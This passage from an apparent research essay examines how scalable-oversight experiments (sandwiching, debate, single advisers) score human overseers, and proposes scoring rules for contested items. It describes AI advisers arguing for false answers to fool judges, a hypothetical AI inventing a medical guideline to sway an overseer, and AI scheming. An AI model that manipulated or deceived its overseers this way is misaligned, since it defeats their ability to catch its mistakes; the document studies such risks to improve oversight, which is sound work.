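Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with an answer key, the gold labels of an existing dataset. This is cheap and quick but less flexible, because the key has only one correct option per question, whereas an expert can decide that an unexpected answer is also right.

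The experiments used questions from two datasets. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, so examiners had already set the answers. QuALITY consists of questions about long texts, written by crowdworkers who had read them. Other crowdworkers then answered the questions and their vote decided the gold label, so this answer key already aggregates individual judgments.

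Both datasets suit sandwiching. Most people couldn't pass a professional exam, but the answers are on record. Anyone who reads a story can check an answer about it, so researchers can make people non-experts by hiding the story or limiting their time with it.

In the experiment, one group answered exam questions, and another had five minutes to answer each question about a story of around 5,000 words. Each person answered 100 questions with help from a chatbot and 100 without.

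| | Exam questions | Stories, five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best prompt | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90% | 94% |

The figures for people exclude one participant in each group who scored so well without the model that it could hardly have improved their score. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which nobody could provide in real oversight.

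Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that unambiguous multiple-choice questions are an unrealistic setting. But some of the story questions were open to interpretation, such as what a story's message was, and participants noticed that the model tended to invent things when answering them. The main results don't break down wrong answers by cause, so they don't show how many were on questions with a doubtful answer key.

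### Debates and single advisers

The next experiments tested debate, in which two experts argue for different answers and a non-expert judge decides between them. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so the honest side should usually win. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Most of the people playing experts came from a university debate team. The experts could read the whole story, but the judge saw only the short quotations they chose to show.

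Michael and colleagues chose QuALITY questions that most readers with only 45 seconds with the story got wrong, but that every reader with unlimited time got right. They also excluded questions that could be answered from a sentence or two of the story. The judge chose between the key's answer and the wrong answer that readers had found most tempting.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 sessions with a single adviser. Dishonest advisers fooled judges 40% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, the advantage of debate disappeared, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of sessions with an adviser. GPT-4 was much worse than people at arguing convincingly for a wrong answer.

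Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time in debates, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help. The researchers had also selected questions more strictly. Every unhurried reader had to answer the question correctly and call it answerable and unambiguous, and the question writer's own answer had to match the readers' vote. The researchers then checked each question by hand.

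They also selected the judges partly for agreement, keeping 21 of 30 candidates based on how often the candidates agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions. This avoided using the answer key to pick the judges, but it could have removed people who read the stories' evidence in an unusual yet reasonable way.

All these results are now historical because the models are several generations old, but the experiments' scoring method is still in use.

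### How many errors came from the questions

Both debate studies reviewed the wrong judgments and recorded one or more causes for each. The table shows the causes that could point to a problem with the question or its answer key.

| Recorded cause | Michael: debates | Michael: adviser | Khan: debates | Khan: adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False assumption in the question, or plainly wrong key | 13% | 4% | no such category | no such category |
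| Question turns on slight differences in meaning | 8% | 0% | no such category | no such category |
| Correct answer requires large inferences or guesses | 4% | 8% | 14% | 4% |

In Michael and colleagues' study, 13% is about 3 of the 24 wrong judgments in debates, and 4% is 1 of the 25 with an adviser. Leaving those cases out would raise accuracy to about 86% in debates and 75% with an adviser, so they don't explain debate's advantage. A fairer check would also leave out the bad questions on which judges' answers happened to match the key.

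The debaters' ratings suggest a bigger problem. The debaters had read the stories, and after each debate they rated whether the key's answer was correct. They called it completely ambiguous or arguable 10% of the time, and leaned towards calling it incorrect another 3%. From these ratings, Michael and colleagues estimated that even an ideal judge would match the key only about 92.5% of the time. On that estimate, the key could account for almost half of the 16 percentage points by which judges in debates fell short of full accuracy.

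The two figures differ partly because the "bad question" category covered only false assumptions and plainly wrong answers. An error on a merely arguable question would have been assigned to another category, such as the judge's inattention. Judges may also have done better on arguable questions than the estimate assumes, because Michael and colleagues told them to pick the answer the question writer had marked correct. A judge could therefore earn a point by guessing what the writer had in mind. The researchers point out that a real user's question has no such writer behind it, and that its meaning depends on why the user is asking.

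Khan and colleagues had no category for bad questions, but another of their results suggests that the stricter filter worked. Combining up to six judges' answers to the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. If the key had been wrong on many questions, careful judges would have agreed on different answers from the key's, and combining their answers would have lowered the score.

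### Did the overseers oversee anything?

Even with a sound answer key, a high score may not mean that an overseer can spot a model's mistakes. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations from Bowman and colleagues' experiment. On exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they didn't consult the model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted what the model told them.

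A rough calculation shows that this could account for the whole gain. Suppose people know the answers to 43% of the exam questions and guess among four options on the rest, which gives their unaided score of 57%. If they instead accept the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right 57% of the time, they will score:

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 75%

That matches their actual score with the model. The calculation assumes that the model does equally well on questions people can't answer, which may be generous. The message counts are weaker evidence, since hard questions probably lead to longer conversations. For the stories, the same calculation gives 72%, short of the actual 77%. Recchia and colleagues also found no link between conversation length and accuracy on the stories. Participants could check the model's claims by searching the story for its quotations.

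Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a score that gives no credit for blind trust. It compares how far the judge believes an AI that argues for the true answer with how far the judge believes one that argues for the false answer:

score difference = ln(belief in the true answer) − ln(belief in the false answer)

The two beliefs come from separate conversations, so they don't have to add up to 1. The table shows three judges of an AI that chooses the true answer 90% of the time. A judge counts as accurate when they think the true answer is the more likely one.

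| Judge | Belief when the AI argues for the truth | Belief when it argues for a falsehood | Accuracy | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the AI completely | 1.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0 |
| Is slightly warier of falsehoods | 0.8 | 0.6 | 90% | 0.29 |
| Usually sees through falsehoods | 0.8 | 0.2 | 100% | 1.39 |

The first two judges are equally accurate, but only the second gives the AI any reason to tell the truth. In a small trial with 100 school mathematics problems, debate had the best score difference of the methods tested, and using a single adviser did worse than letting the judge answer alone. The benchmark still needs an answer key, because the researchers must know which answer is true before they can tell an AI to argue for or against it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues concede that methods which do well on the benchmark may work only where an answer key exists.

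In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested judges who were limited by gaps in their knowledge rather than by a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements on ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Judges chose the statement they believed, read a debate and chose again.

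Debate raised human accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (51% before, 49% after). Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

The human result is encouraging but modest. The debate group started nine points below the 50% that coin tosses would give, so new random guesses alone would have been expected to close that gap. The difference between 58% after a debate and 49% after a session with an adviser is also small enough to be due to chance in groups of this size.

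Carro and colleagues took the true statements from reliable sources such as NASA, but no specialist checked the answer key. Whether one of its general statements, that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, is true depends on what counts as an organ, since printing a piece of tissue is much easier than printing a working kidney. Judges chose between narrower statements, but the researchers used the general ones to classify which judges started with a mistaken belief.

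### The case for a fixed key

With a fixed answer key, researchers can tell when an overseer has come to believe something false. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Experts had verified the answers. Participants estimated which of two answers was right, read GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always correct, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes.

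After the research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. One participant found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be right. Half the participants also received research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer, but these didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with the questions and 74% without. Accepting every answer would have scored 75%.

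Without an answer key, this would have looked like successful oversight, since people checked the AI's work and became more confident in it. Collecting more opinions wouldn't have revealed the problem. If the same argument persuades ten overseers of a false claim about surgery, their separate labels will all agree. To detect the error, researchers need an answer from someone who knows the subject and hasn't been persuaded by the AI.

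Khan and colleagues found a similar danger when they made the AI experts more persuasive. More persuasive debaters and single advisers both won more approval from judges, but the judges became more accurate with the debaters and less accurate with the advisers. Approval can be measured without an answer key, but it would have given the wrong impression of how the advisers affected accuracy.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used nine datasets with fixed labels and let an AI adviser choose which answer to defend. The AI judges were equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, so training a model on their judgments could reinforce its mistakes. In debates, judges were much better at noticing when the model had chosen wrongly.

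This is a strong argument for using a single answer key on settled items. It requires only that researchers can find enough questions with one answer.

### What the filters leave out

Researchers find such questions by selecting items on which informed people agree. The table shows how likely a question is to pass a filter requiring every unhurried reader to choose the key's answer, if readers answer independently.

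| Share of all readers who would choose the key's answer | Passes with three readers | Passes with five readers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 70% | 34% | 17% |
| 50% | 13% | 3% |

The filter keeps most settled questions and removes most contested ones. It is less reliable with only three readers, and 59% of Michael and colleagues' questions had only three. That may be why debaters still found some of the answers arguable. Adding readers would make the key more reliable, but it would also make the test less like work on which qualified people disagree.

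The filters also favour an unusual kind of difficulty, since each question had to be one that most hurried readers got wrong and careful readers agreed on. Many of the tasks for which people want help with oversight stay difficult however long reviewers spend on them. Two reviewers may read a research plan closely and still disagree about whether it is promising, or read a summary of a political dispute and disagree about whether it is fair.

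The reply that suggests hiding a blood-pressure tablet in a father's dinner would almost certainly fail the filter, because three in ten annotators reject it. Accuracy of 84% or 88% on questions about science fiction stories is therefore weak evidence of how well debate would help someone judge that reply. The argument for debate depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. When one debater says that deceiving the father is wrong and the other says that his health matters more, neither has to lie, and the more skilful speaker may win.

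Researchers know about this gap. Michael and colleagues warn that debate might work differently on political or ethical questions. Carro and colleagues left out politically polarised topics because many have no objective answer, so a judge's change of mind wouldn't show that their judgment had improved.

Results from settled questions are still some evidence about contested tasks, but failures are stronger evidence than successes. Contested tasks usually include matters of fact, such as whether the tablet is dangerous when crushed. An overseer whom an AI can easily mislead about facts is unlikely to judge the whole reply well. But an overseer who gets the facts right could still reject a reasonable answer, or let the AI talk them out of a value they hold.

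Putting the contested items back fairly requires a scoring rule that can accept more than one answer. If a single key listed the tablet reply as acceptable, an overseer who rejected it after careful thought would lose a point, and a method that nudged people towards the majority's view would appear to make them more accurate.

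## Scoring overseers when several answers are defensible

A study that puts contested items back into its test can score overseers in at least four ways. It can count how often an overseer agrees with the majority of experts, report accuracy on the settled items alone, accept any answer that a qualified person could defend, or compare each answer with a randomly chosen expert's. The choice of method can affect which overseer ranks first and whether a method of helping overseers appears to work.

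### Four rules and three overseers

Suppose a test contains 100 AI replies, and overseers say whether each one is acceptable. Experts agree about 70 of them. The other 30 recommend deceiving a relative for their own good, like the reply about the hidden tablet. On each of these, 60% of the experts accept the reply because they think such deception can be justified (the majority reading), and 40% reject it because they think it can't (the minority reading).

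Overseer X gets 63 of the 70 settled items right and always follows the majority reading on the contested ones. Overseer Y gets all 70 right and always follows the minority reading. Overseer Z gets 56 right and guesses on the contested items. The table gives their expected scores.

| Scoring rule | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority key | 93 | 70 | 71 |
| Accuracy on settled items only | 90% | 100% | 80% |
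| Credit for any defensible answer | 93 | 100 | 86 |
| Agreement with a random expert | 81 | 82 | 71 |

Under the majority key, X scores all 30 points on the contested items, Z scores about 15 by guessing, and Y scores none. No expert would call any of Y's answers a mistake, yet Y finishes a point behind Z, who got 14 settled items wrong.

Leaving out the contested items puts Y first and X second, because only mistakes now count. However, the score then contains no information about 30% of the work.

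Accepting any defensible answer gives the same order. Each contested item has only two possible answers and both are defensible, so everyone gets 30 extra points, including Z for guessing. The rule is more informative when contested items also have wrong answers. If each contested item had four options, two of them defensible, Z's guesses would earn 15 points instead of 30. Z's total would fall to 71, and X's and Y's would not change.

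Under the random-expert rule, an answer earns the share of experts who would give it, which is 0.6 for the majority reading and 0.4 for the minority reading. X therefore gets 18 points on the contested items and Y gets 12. Y led by seven points on the settled items, so it still wins by one point. If the experts had split 62/38, X would have won. Even a poll of 100 experts has a standard error of about five percentage points, so few studies could determine which of the two should win.

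Under this rule, the most an overseer can expect to score is 88 out of 100. Experts who make no mistakes would agree with a randomly chosen colleague on about 86 items on average. Y's score of 82 is what an expert who holds the minority reading would get, so a study that uses the rule should publish the experts' own score for comparison.

The averages also hide a risk for small studies. If researchers hire one expert to mark the whole test, there is a 60% chance that X gets 93 and Y gets 70, and a 40% chance that X gets 63 and Y gets 100. Over many such studies, X would average 81 and Y would average 82, but no single study would report scores close to those averages.

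Each rule suits a different purpose. The majority key makes sense if the experts' vote has the authority to set policy, but then the 30 items have a right answer and Y has misapplied the policy. Agreement with a random expert suits a service that wants to know how often its advice would match that of whichever professional a client consulted. Accuracy on settled items is the clearest measure of whether overseers catch an AI's mistakes. Credit for any defensible answer can also test whether they accept bad answers to contested questions.

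The choice of scoring rule can also affect whether AI assistance appears to help overseers. Suppose overseers resemble Z when working alone. After talking to an AI assistant, they still get 80% of the settled items right, but now always follow the majority reading on the rest. Their score rises from 71 to 86 under the majority key and from 71 to 74 under the random-expert rule, and stays the same under the other two rules. A study that used only the majority key would report a 15-point gain in accuracy that came entirely from changes in moral opinion.

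### What forced choice does to validation

To give credit for any defensible answer, researchers need to know which answers the experts consider defensible, and experts can't tell them on a form that allows only one answer. Guerdan and colleagues, who recommend response sets for this reason, worked out how forced choice affects the selection of LLM judges. Their model describes a rating in three steps:

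1. The rater has a stable response set, meaning the options they would consistently endorse if they took care.
2. Lapses of attention may add or remove options, which gives the observed response set.
3. If the form demands a single answer, the rater picks one option from the observed set.

For each item i, this gives:

Oᵢ = Fᵢ Eᵢ θᵢ

Here θᵢ lists the share of raters who hold each stable response set. Eᵢ contains the probabilities that lapses turn one set into another, and Fᵢ contains the probabilities of picking each option from each set. Most datasets record only Oᵢ, the share of raters who choose each option.

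According to the forced-choice theorem, researchers can't recover the response sets from Oᵢ, even if raters make no mistakes, unless the form has an option for each possible set. Adding a "both" option is enough for a yes-or-no question, but a five-point scale has 31 possible sets, so it is more practical to let raters tick every score they consider reasonable.

The next table shows how this can mislead someone choosing between two LLM judges. All the raters and judges answer whether the same reply is acceptable.

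| | "Yes" alone | Both reasonable | "No" alone | Say "yes" when forced | Consider "yes" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 20% | 50% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Judge P | 20% | 50% | 30% | 65% | 70% |
| Judge Q | 40% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 40% |

Judge P has the same response sets as the human raters, but when a set contains both answers, P picks "yes" 90% of the time, while people pick it 40% of the time. Judge Q's response sets never contain both answers, yet its forced choices match the human ones perfectly, so standard validation would select Q. If a platform wants to allow replies that at least half of people could accept, P would correctly allow this reply and Q would block it.

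Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. For each way of measuring agreement between a judge and human raters, they picked the judge that scored best and tested it on two practical jobs: deciding which outputs to let through a filter and estimating how many outputs have some property, such as toxicity. Judges selected by standard forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. In an example on the project's code page, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked only fourth under the standard method.

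The typical loss is smaller than 31%, which is the largest they found. An earlier run of the experiment, with eight models, gives a better idea of when the problem arises. Each model answered every item ten times in each format, and the models handled indecision very differently. When a judge called a summary "not fluent", the estimated chance that it would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from 10% to 53% across the models. On this task, a forced-choice measure selected a judge whose estimate of the share of fluent summaries was 28 percentage points further off than the best judge's. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, a standard measure selected the best judge.

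The experiment's datasets contained no response sets from people, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often a person who rejected an option would also have considered it reasonable. They tried a range of values based on their measurements of the language models. The results therefore show how far standard validation could go wrong if people resemble the models in this respect. In the earlier run, the best forced-choice measure did almost as well as response sets when the assumed rate was below about 20% to 30%.

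A team can find out which situation it is in with a small number of ratings. In the earlier run, about 100 ratings collected in both formats were enough to select judges nearly as good as those selected with complete response sets. The advice for teams with only forced choices is less settled. The earlier run favoured Kullback–Leibler divergence as the measure of agreement, while the code page recommends the related Jensen–Shannon divergence.

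### From LLM judges to human overseers

The theorem applies equally to people, because it concerns the form, regardless of who fills it in. In an oversight experiment, forced choice can do damage both when experts create the answer key and when overseers respond to the items. An overseer who considers both answers reasonable and picks one at random will look like Z on the contested items, although Z may have no idea. Overseers should therefore be able to mark every answer they consider acceptable. The study then needs to count both rejecting a defensible answer and accepting an indefensible one as mistakes. Otherwise, an overseer could get full marks by ticking everything.

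The 31% figure measures how much is lost by choosing badly among a particular set of commercial models. Nobody has repeated the test with human overseers, so the figure can't be applied to them.

Asking for ten answers to the same item is also hard to use with people, because they remember what they said. Even for models, the value of repeated answers varies by task. Haldar and Hockenmaier, in *Rating Roulette*, found that LLM judges' scores for the same text differed so much between runs that in the worst cases they were almost arbitrary. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that an LLM judge reached the same verdict 98% of the time when asked twice about an AI agent's performance. A verdict on whether an agent completed its task probably leaves less room for variation than a score for the quality of a text.

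The two tests also have different purposes. Guerdan and colleagues count a judge as good if it makes the decisions that a population of human raters would make, because the judge is there to replace them. An overseer's job is to notice when the AI is wrong. If a group of overseers splits 60/40 on contested items, just as the experts do, that suggests the study recruited suitable people but is little evidence that they can catch mistakes.

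The most important difference is that the judges in these experiments rated fixed outputs, whereas a human overseer may spend half an hour talking to the AI or watching it argue. The AI can change which answers the overseer considers reasonable, and the rating model has no term for this influence. Testing with language models in place of people could hide the problem. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues found in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) that LLM judges of debates on questions without a consensus tended to keep their initial position whichever models were debating.

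### The manipulation objection

Advocates of a strict answer key can object that lenient scoring gives full marks to an overseer whom the AI has manipulated. Suppose an overseer rejects the reply about the hidden tablet because it involves deceiving the father. The AI then invents a medical guideline that recommends hiding tablets in food, and the overseer accepts the reply. Because some experts reject the reply and others accept it, the overseer earns a point both before and after the lie.

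This objection is serious because overseers are supposed to be a check on the AI. If researchers used lenient scores to choose between oversight methods, they could pick one that let the AI steer people on every contested question, including many of the questions about values that people most want to decide for themselves.

But a strict key is not a reliable defence. Suppose a group of overseers starts with the same 60/40 split as the experts, and the AI uses false claims to persuade them all to adopt one reading of each of the 30 contested items. The table shows how the average score changes.

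| Scoring rule | AI pushes everyone to the majority reading | AI pushes everyone to the minority reading |
|---|---|---|
| Majority key | +12 | −18 |
| Settled items only | 0 | 0 |
| Any defensible answer | 0 | 0 |
| Random expert | +2.4 | −3.6 |

The majority key penalises manipulation towards the minority reading, an advantage over lenient scoring. But it scores manipulation towards the majority reading as a 12-point improvement, and an AI trained to please most people would probably push in that direction. All four rules use only the overseer's final answer, so none can distinguish a lie from a good argument. Detecting manipulation requires other evidence, such as the overseer's reasons, the consistency of their answers, or a list of defensible answers drawn up before the AI responds.

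### Requiring reasons

If overseers have to explain each answer, researchers can check the explanations for false claims. The overseer who accepted the hidden tablet would probably cite the guideline, and a pharmacist could establish that no such guideline exists. The study could then withhold the point, even though the answer is defensible. Checking is easier if overseers record an answer and a reason both before and after the AI speaks, because researchers then need to check only the claims that changed the overseer's mind.

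Scoring overseers on their reasons works well against invented facts but less well against other kinds of manipulation. An AI can flatter the overseer, wear them down, or mention only the true facts that favour one side. The overseer may then repeat a respectable argument without knowing what was left out. People can also give reasons that had little to do with their decision, and scoring those reasons tends to favour articulate overseers, who may be no harder to manipulate than anyone else.

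Checking reasons is also slow, judging by the VariErr study's 20 minutes per item. Researchers could save time by checking only the contested items on which an overseer changed their answer.

### Checking consistency within a reading

An overseer who thinks well-meant deception is acceptable should accept it in similar cases. If a study includes 15 pairs of contested items that raise the same issue in different settings, X and Y would each follow the same reading within every pair. Z would do so in about half of the pairs, and would have less than a 0.4% chance of doing so in 13 or more. This check can therefore distinguish Z's guesses from Y's principles, even with only two options per item, where giving credit for any defensible answer could not.

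The pairs are even more useful if the AI argues for the majority reading on one item and the minority reading on the other. Overseers with a settled view will give the same reading both times, while those who follow the AI will switch. This resembles the score difference that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed, but it doesn't require anyone to know which side is right.

Researchers could also compare each overseer's AI-assisted answers with their unassisted ones. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes LLM judges that are given examples of one expert's past scores in order to reproduce that expert's standards, rather than a standard pooled from several experts. A study could use the same method to predict an overseer's answers from earlier answers given without the AI. If the overseer's assisted answers differ from the predictions much more than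 a second set of unassisted answers does, the assistance has changed how they judge.

Consistency has two weaknesses as a test. People can have good reasons for treating two apparently similar cases differently, so inconsistent verdicts justify reading the transcript but don't prove manipulation. And if an AI changes an overseer's general outlook, the overseer's verdicts will still be consistent. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* describes an LLM judge that repeated its own verdicts 98% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's built-in scoring on only 56% of 2,160 task attempts.

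A comparison group can help researchers detect whether an AI has changed overseers' outlook. If unassisted overseers split 60/40 on the contested items and assisted ones split 95/5, the AI has evidently influenced their answers. With 40 people in each group, a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The AI may have persuaded people with a good argument, but researchers would know which conversations to read to find out.

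### Fixing the defensible answers in advance

Researchers can ask experts to list the defensible answers before the experiment, without showing them the AI's arguments or the overseers' responses. Otherwise, an AI that is persuasive enough to fool the overseers might also persuade the researchers that its answer was defensible. Making the list beforehand also prevents researchers from excusing their favourite method's mistakes as differences of opinion.

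The list of defensible answers should come from several experts, because one expert could leave out answers that equally qualified colleagues would defend. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) found that experts who evaluated business proposals applied different but reasonable standards, and concluded that a single stable expert standard may not always exist.

Scoring also requires a threshold for how many experts must support an answer. Suppose ten experts mark every answer they consider defensible, and an answer is accepted if at least two mark it. An answer that 20% of all experts would support has a 62% chance of being accepted. A wrong answer that each expert marks by mistake 5% of the time has a 9% chance. Requiring three votes would exclude almost all such mistakes, but it would also exclude the 20% view about two-thirds of the time. It is better to keep the threshold at two and ask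 the experts to recheck answers with only two or three votes.

Specialists who don't know the best answer can still help by ruling some out. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use the example of a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient but is sure that the problem isn't heart disease. For questions with K options and one right answer, they pick an option at random and ask the relevant specialist about it. If specialists reject the options they are asked about, and q is the share of those items on which an AI avoided the rejected option, the AI's estimated accuracy is:

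accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, an AI that avoids the rejected option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 70%. Rejecting one option is less informative than giving a full answer, so at that accuracy it takes almost four times as many rejections to get an equally precise estimate.

The formula needs adjusting when several answers are defensible. Suppose a question has K = 4 options, of which m = 2 are defensible. Someone who guesses will avoid a randomly chosen wrong option with probability q = 75%. The formula would put their accuracy at 25%, although half of their guesses are defensible. The correct estimate is 1 − (K − m)(1 − q), which gives 50%. The method can score overseers on contested items, but only after experts have decided how many answers are defensible.

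Language models seem poorly suited to telling settled items from contested ones. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested them on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence is meant to be more grammatically acceptable than the other. Human judges gave the intended answer too little support on 5.5% of the pairs, but a panel of models flagged only 1.7%. When the models rated each sentence separately, they found more doubtful pairs but also flagged more good ones. No model or panel was worth more than one human judge.

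*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) first has experts apply the written standards separately. If agreement is too low, senior experts look for ambiguities. The team then tests whether an automated judge reproduces the experts' decisions. This order is sensible, and an oversight study could follow it with human overseers. Letting experts record that both answers are defensible would make revisions to the standards less likely to hide a real difference in values.

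A fixed list of defensible answers prevents the AI from changing the answer key, but the AI can still lie to move an overseer from one listed answer to another. If the list were combined with reasons and matched pairs, the main remaining gap would be an AI that permanently changes people's views by presenting a one-sided selection of true facts. It is hard to say when that becomes manipulation, because human advocates do it all the time.

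### When experts disagree about a fact

Giving overseers credit for any defensible answer is appropriate when experts have different values or can reasonably interpret the question in different ways. If the experts disagree about a fact, some of them are wrong, and it may be impossible to tell which.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that AI safety research is full of questions with several defensible answers. They consider plans to have AI agents do more and more of this research. Some of the tasks are "crisp", such as proving a theorem, where people can verify success and experts agree. Others are "fuzzy", with no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. People can supervise some fuzzy tasks easily, such as recognising a bus in a picture, but their judgment on others is systematically flawed.

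One of their examples is deciding how much an experiment on a test model shows about whether the next AI system is scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Experts might split 60/40 on whether the experiment is reassuring. But the next system either is scheming or isn't, so this disagreement is more like the cardiologists' disagreement about a new drug than one about deceiving a parent.

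All four scoring rules can fail on such a question. Crediting any defensible answer gives full marks to people who will turn out to be wrong. The majority key does the same if the majority is mistaken. Bowkis and colleagues note that 19th-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, so an answer key based on their votes would have penalised anyone who doubted it. Comparing overseers with a random expert rewards them for sharing the experts' biases.

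Leaving out questions with several defensible answers may be the worst option. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training an AI to win human approval concentrates its remaining errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them. These errors probably often occur on questions where experts disagree or are confidently wrong. A test limited to settled questions could therefore exclude many of the mistakes that matter most.

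It is better to ask overseers for probabilities and score them once the facts are known. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If an overseer gives a 60% chance that a safety test will predict a later model's behaviour, and it doesn't, the score is 0.36. An overseer who said 30% would get 0.09, and one who said 95% would get 0.90. A single score is weak evidence of an overseer's judgement, since 60% may have been reasonable given what was known at the time, but a pattern over many questions is informative.

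Researchers can't always wait for the answer, because they might learn that an AI was scheming only after its developer had released it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes for waiting. One is sandwiching, and the other is to use finished research projects whose results appeared after the AI's training data ended. Researchers would give the AI and its overseers the notes and code from partway through a project, then see whether they reach the right conclusion.

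Finished projects seem the more promising substitute, because they involved questions that divided experts at the time and now have answers. The overseers must not know the results, which could be difficult to ensure in a small field. The published results could also be wrong. And because the method relies on questions that somebody managed to answer, it will underrepresent those that stay open for decades.

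Scoring questions one at a time also fails to test whether overseers can combine evidence that shares the same weaknesses, a skill that Bowkis and colleagues consider essential. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that a system is safe. Starting from even odds, an overseer who treats the papers as independent will conclude that the odds are 1,024 to 1. If all ten rest on the same unproven assumption about how AI systems work, the justified odds may be little better than 2 to 1. The overseer could assess every paper correctly and still overestimate the odds of safety by a factor of about 500. Tests for this kind of work should therefore include questions about whole bodies of evidence and leave some of the connections between the pieces for the overseer to find.

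### What a study should report

Researchers should report how they decided which items were settled, contested or factual but unresolved, and how many experts took part. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) give advice on validating automated graders in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* that also applies here. They say that one careful person may be enough to label an objective feature, but subjective features need several. Raters should ideally not know the automated grader's decisions or the result the researchers expect. Dubois and colleagues also recommend reporting how far the raters agreed and including rare categories and borderline cases in the sample. They allow researchers to combine subjective ratings by majority vote, but on contested items that would recreate the majority key.

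For overseers like X, Y and Z, two numbers are more useful than any single score. If s is an overseer's accuracy on the 70 settled items and m is the share of contested items on which they follow the majority reading, then:

majority key = 70s + 30m

any defensible answer = 70s + 30

random expert = 70s + 30 × (0.6m + 0.4(1 − m))

If the study reports that Y scored 100% on the settled items and followed the majority reading on 0% of the contested ones, readers can apply whichever scoring rule they prefer. The study should also report the share of answers outside the experts' list if contested items have indefensible options.

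Researchers who aren't sure whether an item is contested can report a range of scores. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* provides tools for doing this when information about the items is incomplete. In the simplest version, X's score would lie between 63 and 93 and Y's between 70 and 100, depending on whether the 30 doubtful items have one right answer and which answer it is. These ranges overlap so much that researchers shouldn't rank the two.

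To address the manipulation objection, a study should report how unassisted and assisted overseers split on the contested items, how often they changed their answers, and how often they switched readings when the AI switched sides. If it scores explanations, it should also report how many changed answers relied on a false claim.

The study should also name the scorer. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, three automatic evaluators judged the same task attempts, and pairs of them agreed between 56% and 78% of the time. Dubois and colleagues recommend that a language model used for scoring explain its decision and cite the relevant passage before it gives a grade, so that a person can check its work.

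Finally, researchers should publish each overseer's answer to each item, with a random code in place of the overseer's name, along with each expert's judgments. Anyone can then correct the key and recalculate the scores if later evidence settles a disputed fact or if they think an item was on the wrong list.
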